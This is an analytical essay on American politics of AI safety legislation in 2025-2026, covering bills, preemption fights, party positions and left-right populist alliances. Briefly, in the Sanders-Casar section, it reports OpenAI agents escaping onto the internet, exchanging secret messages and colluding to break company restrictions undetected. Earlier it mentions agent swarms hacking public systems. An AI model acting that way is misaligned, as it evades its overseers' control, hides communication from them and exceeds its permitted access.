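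Six months later, its sponsors were still asking for a vote. In a letter to congressional leaders that Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that swarms of AI agents had recently hacked public websites and systems, and that industry-run evaluations were not enough. On September 29, 2026, Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* that, for national security reasons, testing models before release should be mandatory. The next day he chaired a hearing on who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described his stance as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

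A bill followed almost at once, this time with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both criminal and civil law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

Hawley's bills are good evidence of his own position, because cosponsoring a bill puts a senator on record before voters, donors and the president, and he has done so repeatedly against his party's line. But a bill needs only one member from each party to be bipartisan, and a cosponsor risks little if the leadership never schedules a vote. Bipartisan pairs of sponsors are common in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has a bill against AI-assisted fraud with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, has one with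 an Illinois Democrat about labeling AI-generated material in federal officials' publications. The tracker lists both bills as "introduced."

The number of Republicans who join Hawley would be a more informative measure of bipartisan appeal. Blackburn's support for S. 2938 is stronger evidence of that appeal than another Democrat's would be, but two Republican senators are a small minority of their party.

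### The fight over state laws

The most famous vote on AI in Congress was about preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill containing a moratorium that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years.

Supporters of preemption point out that developers offer the same model nationwide. They argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China, and that small companies would suffer most. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed safety rules for advanced models, so a moratorium would leave most of the industry with none. A broad moratorium would have blocked the AI safety law that California passed in September 2025, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

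Many Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium is weak evidence of how many senators agree with advocates of AI regulation, who often cite it as proof that their cause is bipartisan. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it, and senators gain little by voting for a proposal that is certain to lose. Others opposed the moratorium for reasons unrelated to advanced AI. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and on the use of musicians' voices, an important issue in Nashville. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about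 AI*, Anusha Mathur suggests that the proposal had drawn so much condemnation that Senate Republicans had little choice.

The vote showed that almost no Republican senator would publicly defend blocking the states from regulating AI while Congress offered nothing in exchange. This doesn't establish that they supported regulation, but it helps explain what happened next.

House Republican leaders tried in late 2025 to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, then gave up. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation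 for Congress.

The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans appeared to agree but differed over what AI would do to children and voters. A senior Democratic aide told Politico for *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026) that few people were taking the plan seriously, and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said talks with the White House were still "at that conceptual level."

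A House version, the FRONTIER Act, was sponsored by Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had chaired the 2024 task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It offers an exchange that was missing in 2025. Large developers would have to publish a plan that includes whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and in return the bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that the preemption had made the bill unpopular with some AI safety advocates and some Democrats. Trahan said the bill should "just be the start."

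Democrats disagree about preemption, mostly over what they would want in return. Cantwell opposes it if the federal standard is too weak, which suggests that she might accept it with a strong one. Ted Lieu has used the spread of state laws as a bargaining tool. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*, he said he had asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation from 17 states or from Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, pointed to Trahan's work in September 2026 as an example of what his party was doing on AI. He would probably have avoided any association with preemption if opposing it had become a test of party loyalty.

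### How party leaders answered the September warnings

In early September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten human existence, and Amodei called for a slowdown. Party leaders had to respond within days.

Trump called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could police themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its lead over China. Jeffries called for slower development to avoid a potential catastrophe. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) observed in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that the panic in Congress was mostly among Democrats.

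Republican leaders were less united than those statements suggest. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told reporters that AI posed "potential consequential risks" and that guardrails for the most advanced models made sense to him, but he also wanted a "light touch" and said that some people always describe the worst case. Even Johnson said that "we may need to do something," but he added that Congress was not the expert and that he had never used an AI chatbot. Tillis, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium, rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax. He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, after which Congress might turn some of them into law.

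A Republican voter looking for a cue that week could therefore have found at least two. Trump's was far more prominent, but anyone who followed the Senate closely would have heard Thune, the party's leader there, disagree with him. Thune thought the disagreement might be resolved. He told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that the threats were real and that the president was "not really dug in."

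### The Thune and Klobuchar bill

Thune and Klobuchar won the Commerce Committee's approval for an AI accountability bill in the previous Congress, and in September 2026 they were negotiating a stronger successor with Cruz. According to *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), a report from the North Dakota radio station KFGO, the proposal would require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, report them and take steps to prevent harm.

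Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted a role for federal courts, two Senate aides told Rozen (2026) for *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would let the government stop the release of an unsafe model and would override state AI laws.

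In principle, a power to block releases is stronger than anything in S. 2938. The Senate's top Republican was negotiating over that power in the same week that the president, also a Republican, called the danger a hoax.

The talks quickly lost momentum. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, saw essentially no chance of action before the midterms. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Obernolte told Kight and colleagues that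 he doubted a few more weeks in session would help.

Cruz confirmed the standstill at the end of the month. He told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress.

### One objection on September 29

That same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set binding technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, as he had to Hawley's bill in 2023, so the request failed.

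Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected to the bill because he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted "independent judges" to have a role. He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," and said Congress should not legislate hastily. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored the bill, replied in effect that the alternative was to trust companies to regulate themselves just as they prepared for enormous stock offerings.

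Democrats knew that one Republican could stop the request, so they may have made it partly to put an objection on the record five weeks before an election. Cruz said he shared concerns about AI safety and was still working on a catastrophic risk bill. His stated objections were about which institution should decide and whether the states should keep their laws. Jacobson and colleagues found that state legislators in both parties worried about AI but disagreed over policy tools, and the Senate seems to have divided similarly.

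While Cruz was objecting in the Senate, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members were having lunch at the White House with Amodei and other technology executives. Asked why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." Trump and the executives also signed a joint statement that made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn the statement's steps into law. The statement didn't commit Trump to anything, but its position was softer than the one he had taken two weeks earlier.

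| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Main requirement | Position by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers must join a federal testing program before they release a model | In the Commerce Committee |
| Catastrophic risk bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Developers must guard against catastrophic harm | Talks at a standstill |
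| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Binding standards, with government access 45 days before release | Stopped by Cruz's objection |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Public safety plans, with three years of preemption | No House vote |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | People must be able to shut down powerful models | No House vote |

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, including some meant to help the industry grow. Four of the five featured bills have a sponsor from each party. The large number of bills may have made agreement harder, since a senator who liked the idea of safety rules could support one plan and reject the rest.

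Solender notes that the major bipartisan laws Congress has passed in recent years often came around a crisis, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that followed the COVID-19 pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The September warnings led to new caucuses, letters and speeches, but the disaster described in the warnings had not happened. Schatz drew the same distinction when he said the Senate should come back before the election if there was a "catastrophic event."

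### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI became an issue when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader. On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both and named three priorities for the party: affordability, accountability and AI safety.

Hickenlooper (2026) asked for outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human control. He also proposed a select committee on AI, arguing in part that it would keep constant attention on the subject, "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests."

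This is a bid for issue ownership. If it succeeds, it would help Democrats win elections but could make it harder for Republicans to vote for their bills. Hickenlooper's letter also lists catastrophic risk alongside energy costs, farmers' water and entry-level jobs, so a Republican who agreed with him only about biological weapons might see the whole list as a Democratic program.

Van Hollen's answer gave more weight to cooperation. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) summarized his plan on November 23. It begins with moving bipartisan bills through the Senate and creating a bipartisan joint committee. It also includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the harm their products cause. Hawley has sponsored bills for both, so a Democratic majority leader would have at least one Republican to work with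 on these two points.

The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails in the next Congress. Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (2026) reported that members of both parties had formed a new caucus to work on safety legislation. Congress began its work on AI with caucuses in 2017, so another one is modest progress. Any bill would still have to get past the filibuster and Trump's veto.

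### Counting members of Congress

Individual bills show what a few members think, but Mathur tried to cover all of Congress for her June 2026 article in NOTUS. She collected public statements and bills from as many members as she could and classified the members as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. She found enough material for 256 of the 535 voting members.

| | Generally positive | Generally critical | Mixed (by subtraction) |
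|---|---|---|---|
| 134 Democrats | Under 15% | Nearly 60% | Over 25% |
| 118 Republicans | Nearly 70% | Under 15% | Over 15% |

The party totals, with three independents, come to 255, one short of the figure Mathur gives. One missing member would change either party's percentages by less than a point. The 279 members she could not classify matter much more. Members with no record on AI may have no view on it, and people without strong views probably divide less sharply by party. If so, the count overstates how far Congress as a whole had sorted by party.

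Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective." She was likely to count members as critical of AI if they had sponsored new safeguards or spoken skeptically about it, and as positive if they had called for deregulation to advance it, as Senator Mike Lee of Utah did when he argued for faster permits for AI infrastructure. A senator can want data centers to get permits quickly and also want the government to test the models that run in them, but these positions fall at opposite ends of her scale.

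She then emailed the members to ask whether she had placed them correctly. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements, together fewer than one in five of those she had sorted. Many Democratic offices objected to the word "critical," saying their member had a more nuanced view, and she moved about a dozen Democrats out of that group. Without those changes, roughly 68% of the Democrats would have been classed as critical, almost exactly the share of Republicans classed as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to move its member from mixed to *very* positive.

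One could object that Mathur let politicians influence how she labeled them. Dave Min, a California Democrat, was among those she relabeled. At a roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, he had said he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. After Mathur emailed him, he sent a statement that also praised the technology, and she changed his label to mixed, though his views may not have changed.

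The corrections may be the most useful part of the exercise for understanding party identity, because a position marks that identity only if politicians want voters to associate them with it. In June 2026 Republicans were comfortable being the party in favor of AI, but many Democrats did not want to be the party against it. Mathur suggests that campaign money and real worry about China are among the reasons. Five months later Hickenlooper was urging his colleagues to make AI safety a priority. Democrats may find "AI safety" an easier label to accept than "critical of AI."

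### What "critical" covers

The two labels also differ in meaning. Among the Democrats Mathur quotes, Ron Wyden of Oregon fears what the executive branch could do to people's privacy, and Chellie Pingree of Maine talks about constituents losing their jobs. Greg Landsman of Ohio lists the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. None of them mentions loss of control or an AI-assisted attack that kills large numbers of people.

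Other Democrats clearly do have catastrophe in mind. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's model Claude to collect and analyze statements by every member of Congress about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Don Beyer, who is studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75, stood out. He said he did not want "to be calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously." Mathur's scale could easily put him and Pingree in the same group.

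The opposite confusion arises among Republicans. Thune sounds positive when he talks about a race with China and the "huge upside" of AI, but he has also spent years on a bill about the risks of the most advanced models. The Republicans Mathur quotes gave her their opinions of regulation, China and power plants, so her count doesn't measure how many of them think a catastrophe is possible.

Mathur's data are good evidence that members who speak about AI had sorted by party in their general attitude toward the industry and its regulation. Her count predates the September warnings, and nobody has published a comparable one for catastrophic risk. A count of positions on AI safety would need to record separately whether each member thinks mass harm is a serious possibility, supports mandatory testing, and would override state laws. Hawley and Thune, for example, might both consider mass harm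 a serious possibility but disagree about overriding state laws.

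## Populist conservatives and progressives on AI

Josh Hawley belongs to the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and put workers, families and communities before industry growth. Some of the best-known populist conservatives are not in Congress, so they are not included in a count of its members' positions. On AI, populist conservatives often attack the same companies as progressive Democrats do, and in September 2026 people from both groups appeared on stage together.

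### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, held a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly on September 15, a few days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, spoke first, followed by Steve Bannon, who helped run Trump's winning 2016 campaign and later advised him in the White House.

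Sanders warned that an AI more intelligent than humans would escape human control, "with potentially catastrophic consequences," according to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, a Bloomberg report by Shepard and Birnbaum (2026). Bannon told the audience that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk." Sanders also said that a handful of the world's richest people were making virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon accused the chief executives of AI companies of wanting the public to carry the risk, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits.

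Bannon and Sanders disagreed about who should act. Bannon wanted Trump to use executive action because he thought legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while." Sanders wanted a law, although he said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. An executive order is quicker than a law but easier for the next president to cancel. Each man's preference also fits his opinion of Trump. Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing." Neither plan looked promising while Trump opposed new rules.

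They also disagreed about China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home. It would be hard to do both at once, though Sanders's bill on superintelligence, introduced the following week, lists export controls as one way to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

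The event is weak evidence about the speakers' followers, because an organizer can easily find two unlikely allies to appear together. But Bannon's living depends on Trump's most committed supporters. If they already associated fear of AI with Democrats, he would have had good reason not to praise Sanders's account of it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the bill on September 23 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders's office had announced it three weeks earlier in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where the two cited an incident in July. More than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks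 to notice.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or if its general abilities were great enough. Descriptions of the bill differ on how great those abilities must be. The summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, while Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says a system must beat human performance in most areas.

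Work on other advanced systems would pause at once. The threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure in Hawley's testing bill. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

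Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

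The strongest criticism of the drafting comes from libertarians. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a separate clause that outlaws any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to hack around restrictions, and Sanders and Casar had themselves said that existing models can do both. The clause covers possession as well as development, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Reason is probably right that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. Supporters may not mind, since Sanders says he wants to hit the brakes, but a senator who wanted only to prevent a future danger would have to vote to ban products that people already use.

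Other conservatives rejected the remedy but said less about the risk. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) called the industry's growth a "convenient excuse" for a socialist senator to seek more government control. A proposal for a new Cabinet department is easy to criticize on those grounds.

Casar seems to have noticed the problem. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thought it might win some Republican votes.

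### Republican bills in Utah and Florida

Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia's House Bill 286 in Utah would have required companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans and report serious incidents. It would also have protected employees who raised safety concerns. *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner, defended the bill partly by listing what it left out, including a new regulator and a right for private citizens to sue.

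On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the leader of Utah's Senate a memo opposing HB 286, a state AI bill. The entire argument of *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is one sentence, which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The bill's Republican sponsor in the state Senate said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026), a public radio station in Salt Lake City, asked. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, but the bill went well beyond that subject.

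Days after the memo, the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Fiefia blames the White House. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he said the administration never explained what was wrong with the bill.

When Fiefia argued for the bill on the House floor, he described a teenager who had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the company had rushed the product out to beat a competitor and ignored its own safety procedures. That argument links child safety to the safety plans that people worried about catastrophe also want. *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), took the same approach and backed the Republican bill against the Republican White House.

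In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis warned of an "age of darkness and deceit" and pushed for an "AI Bill of Rights." The version the state Senate passed would have required parental consent before minors used companion chatbots, made AI systems identify themselves, and restricted the use of AI-generated likenesses, according to FSU College of Law's *AI Governance*. It would also have limited government contracts with some AI vendors. DeSantis said much about AI's dangers, but the bill had little to do with catastrophic risk.

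Only two Florida senators, both Republicans, voted against the state's AI Bill of Rights. The House never took it up, and it died on March 13. DeSantis then called a special session in April, partly to revive the bill. The Senate approved the new version 37–1 (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*), but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, still refused to consider it.

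WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* reports Perez's view that AI policy belongs at the federal level, which is also Trump's position. But Perez was also feuding with DeSantis over many other issues. He blocked the governor's plan for wider vaccine exemptions in the same session, as the Miami Herald reported, and the two chambers could barely negotiate a budget. It is hard to know whether the bill would have passed under a speaker on better terms with DeSantis. The lopsided Senate votes are clearer evidence that many elected Republicans will support AI rules that protect children and consumers.

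### Humans First and the data centers

Some of the conservative opposition comes from activists. Humans First describes itself as a grassroots group fighting for an "America First AI policy." Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009 to protest government spending. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, campaigned for Trump in 2016. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* quotes him telling Republicans to "get their heads out of the sand" about data centers.

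When Humans First organized protests against data centers, liberals turned up with anti-Trump signs. Conservative outlets disowned the group, and critics called it astroturf, a left-wing front made to look like a popular movement. Barron answered that Trump's own movement had grown by converting people who were not yet Republicans. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence at the White House.

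The critics' charge could do harm even if it is wrong, because a conservative who is angry about a data center may stay home if he sees the protest as a marker of belonging to the other party. But anger about data centers does not depend on Humans First. In November, voters rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject.

### What each camp wants

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides AI politics into six groups:

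- The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance and wants one federal law in place of state rules.
- The AI Safety faction fears catastrophe and wants binding rules on the leading companies, with support from both parties.
- The AI Ethics faction has influence over policy but does not spend money on elections.
- AI Populists, on the left, think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology itself.
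- MAGA Populists, named for Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, share much of that distrust from the right.
- Pragmatists work mainly on the text of bills.

Sanders talks about billionaires like an AI Populist and about loss of control like the AI Safety faction, so he does not fit neatly into either group. Bannon combines the same two themes on the right. The guide is more useful for distinguishing the themes than for classifying either man, since a person can want to take AI away from its owners without believing that it might kill anyone.

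The table compares what populist conservatives and progressives propose for six shared grievances. Neither camp has an official platform, so the entries describe prominent people and bills.

| Grievance | Populist conservatives' remedy | Progressives' remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs: AI may displace workers | Often vague | No new data centers until a federal law ensures "prosperity" as well as safety |
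| Children: chatbots can harm them | Parental consent in Florida, published child-protection plans in Utah | A federal law against releasing products that harm families |
| Data centers: they burden nearby towns | Protests and limits on construction | A national moratorium, and state pauses such as New York's |
| Corporate power: a few rich men decide | Presidential action, with states free to regulate | Federal charters, and a tax on AI companies' stock to pay for a public wealth fund |
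| Human dignity: machines replace human contact | Little beyond making AI systems identify themselves | Little beyond general principles |
| Loss of control: AI may escape its makers | Presidential action, and no American chips for China | A ban on superintelligence, a pause and a treaty with China |

The two camps agree most about children and least about jobs. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* admits that the labor question is uncomfortable for Republicans, probably because the obvious answers involve taxes, unions or government orders to business. Concerns about dignity have led to the fewest proposals. Schneier cites customers who must talk to an AI agent to get help, and he thinks such complaints have philosophical merit but little political force.

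### Two proposals that separate the motives

Populist conservatives and progressives may share a fear or only an opponent, and proposals that would satisfy just one of these motives can help show which.

Hawley and Sanders have both proposed mandatory testing of the most advanced models, though only Sanders's bill would let the government refuse to approve a model. Testing would not lower anyone's electricity bill or save a job, and a rich company could easily afford it. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have a much stronger reason to support it than people who merely resent the industry. This suggests that at least one leading populist conservative and one leading progressive share a fear of catastrophe.

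Other populist conservatives have asked for less. Fiefia wanted companies to publish their own plans, and DeSantis's bill did not deal with dangerous capabilities. In his speech, Bannon put cutting off China ahead of any regulation at home. Testing therefore has support in both camps, but probably from only a small part of each.

A data center moratorium appeals to more people, and for much more varied reasons. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsored it in the House. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The first finding in the Senate draft is about experts' warnings of "catastrophic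 consequences."

The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and guard against existential risks from AI, according to the forum summary *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. Without this restriction, companies could build abroad. Bannon would presumably like the effect on China, but he wants a ban that would remain even if Beijing passed such laws.

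For Sanders, the moratorium is partly a way to force Congress to regulate AI, but many opponents of data centers have other goals. If Congress passed a strict safety law, Sanders's moratorium could end, but a farmer worried about his water would still object to a data center next door. The farmer might be satisfied if the company found another source of water and paid for its own power, but that wouldn't address Sanders's worry about superintelligence.

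Progressives also have trouble uniting their own party behind the moratorium. BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* reported that some Democrats rejected the bill as "China First" and "idiocy." New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause, but the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez had wanted three years.

Sanders, Bannon and Hawley seem to share a concern about catastrophic risk from AI, but the larger movement around them is united mainly by a common opponent. That movement is strongest in its opposition to data centers, which people can join without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

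### Reasons to expect the alliance to last or to break

Progressives and libertarian Republicans have worked together against government surveillance for years, despite disagreeing about most of what government should do. Casar hopes to extend that cooperation to AI, starting with the companies that sell Americans' personal data. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia are already working with Democrats to limit AI surveillance.

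Cooperation is also easier because the allies often only need to block a policy. When preemption of state AI laws came back in late 2025, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia opposed it as a matter of states' rights, and Senator Chris Murphy saw it as the work of an industry that "controls this White House." Weigel (2025) quoted both in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. They could oppose preemption together without agreeing on any safety rule, and they could do so again whenever the industry asked Congress to override the states.

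Passing a law takes more agreement, and President Trump is putting pressure on the Republicans in the alliance. In Utah, the White House needed only one sentence to do this. Leicht argues that turning against AI would be difficult for Republicans because it would break up the partnership between Trump's movement and his supporters in the technology industry.

Democrats have reasons of their own to leave. Gage writes that AI Populists want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry's money. That may be a good way to win elections, but Republican allies would get little credit for helping. Others in the party think the approach is a mistake. Saunders describes a report by Dave Vorland, published by Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology industry group. Vorland argues that Democrats have lost working-class voters and young men by being hostile to technology companies.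 He cites polling from November 2025 in which the seven largest technology companies had an average net favorability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category stood at −2. The industry has an obvious interest in Vorland's conclusion, but judging by the polling, voters who cheer attacks on Big Tech may still like the companies they use every day.

Casar's skinny bill would be a fair test of the alliance because it drops the proposed new department, the part conservatives disliked most. He would still have to define what the bill bans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

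## Attempts to link AI safety to effective altruism, doomers and censorship

Since 2024, prominent Republicans have accused AI safety groups of serving someone else's agenda, as critics of Humans First did when they called it a left-wing front. The accusation is usually about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, because some of its donors fund much of the work on AI safety.

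The accusations are that rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI, that leading AI companies want safety rules to shut out competitors, and that safety testing would let officials censor the output of AI models. None of them concerns whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a Republican who believed all three could dismiss the warnings without considering that risk.

### A Politico investigation in 2023

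Much of the evidence comes from Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A 1970 law allows such arrangements, and other groups also pay for fellows in Congress.

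Horizon's fellows worked for both parties. Chuck Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, two of them Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the institute did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks," and that it valued ideological diversity.

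Open Philanthropy had also provided nearly all the funding, $97 million, for a technology think tank at Georgetown University, and had given more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large research organization that advises the government. In April 2023 a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. After Alstott and others testified that September, the Republican senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul."

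The experts who objected were mostly worried about harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction." The left-wing blog Naked Capitalism soon took up the story in *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which accused the network of writing policy to suit Silicon Valley.

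Conservatives adopted the same vocabulary. In April 2024, The Federalist (2024), a conservative online magazine, described an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists. It was responding to the appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to work on AI safety at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* attacked the same appointment from the left. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe or extinction.

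The Federalist reported that Christiano saw a 50/50 chance of AI causing human extinction. The Daily Beast quoted a conditional estimate, a 50% chance of "doom" once AI systems are as intelligent as humans. The Federalist also added a partisan element that the story had lacked in 2023, noting that Moskovitz had spent more than $50 million to help elect Joe Biden.

### Ted Cruz's letters

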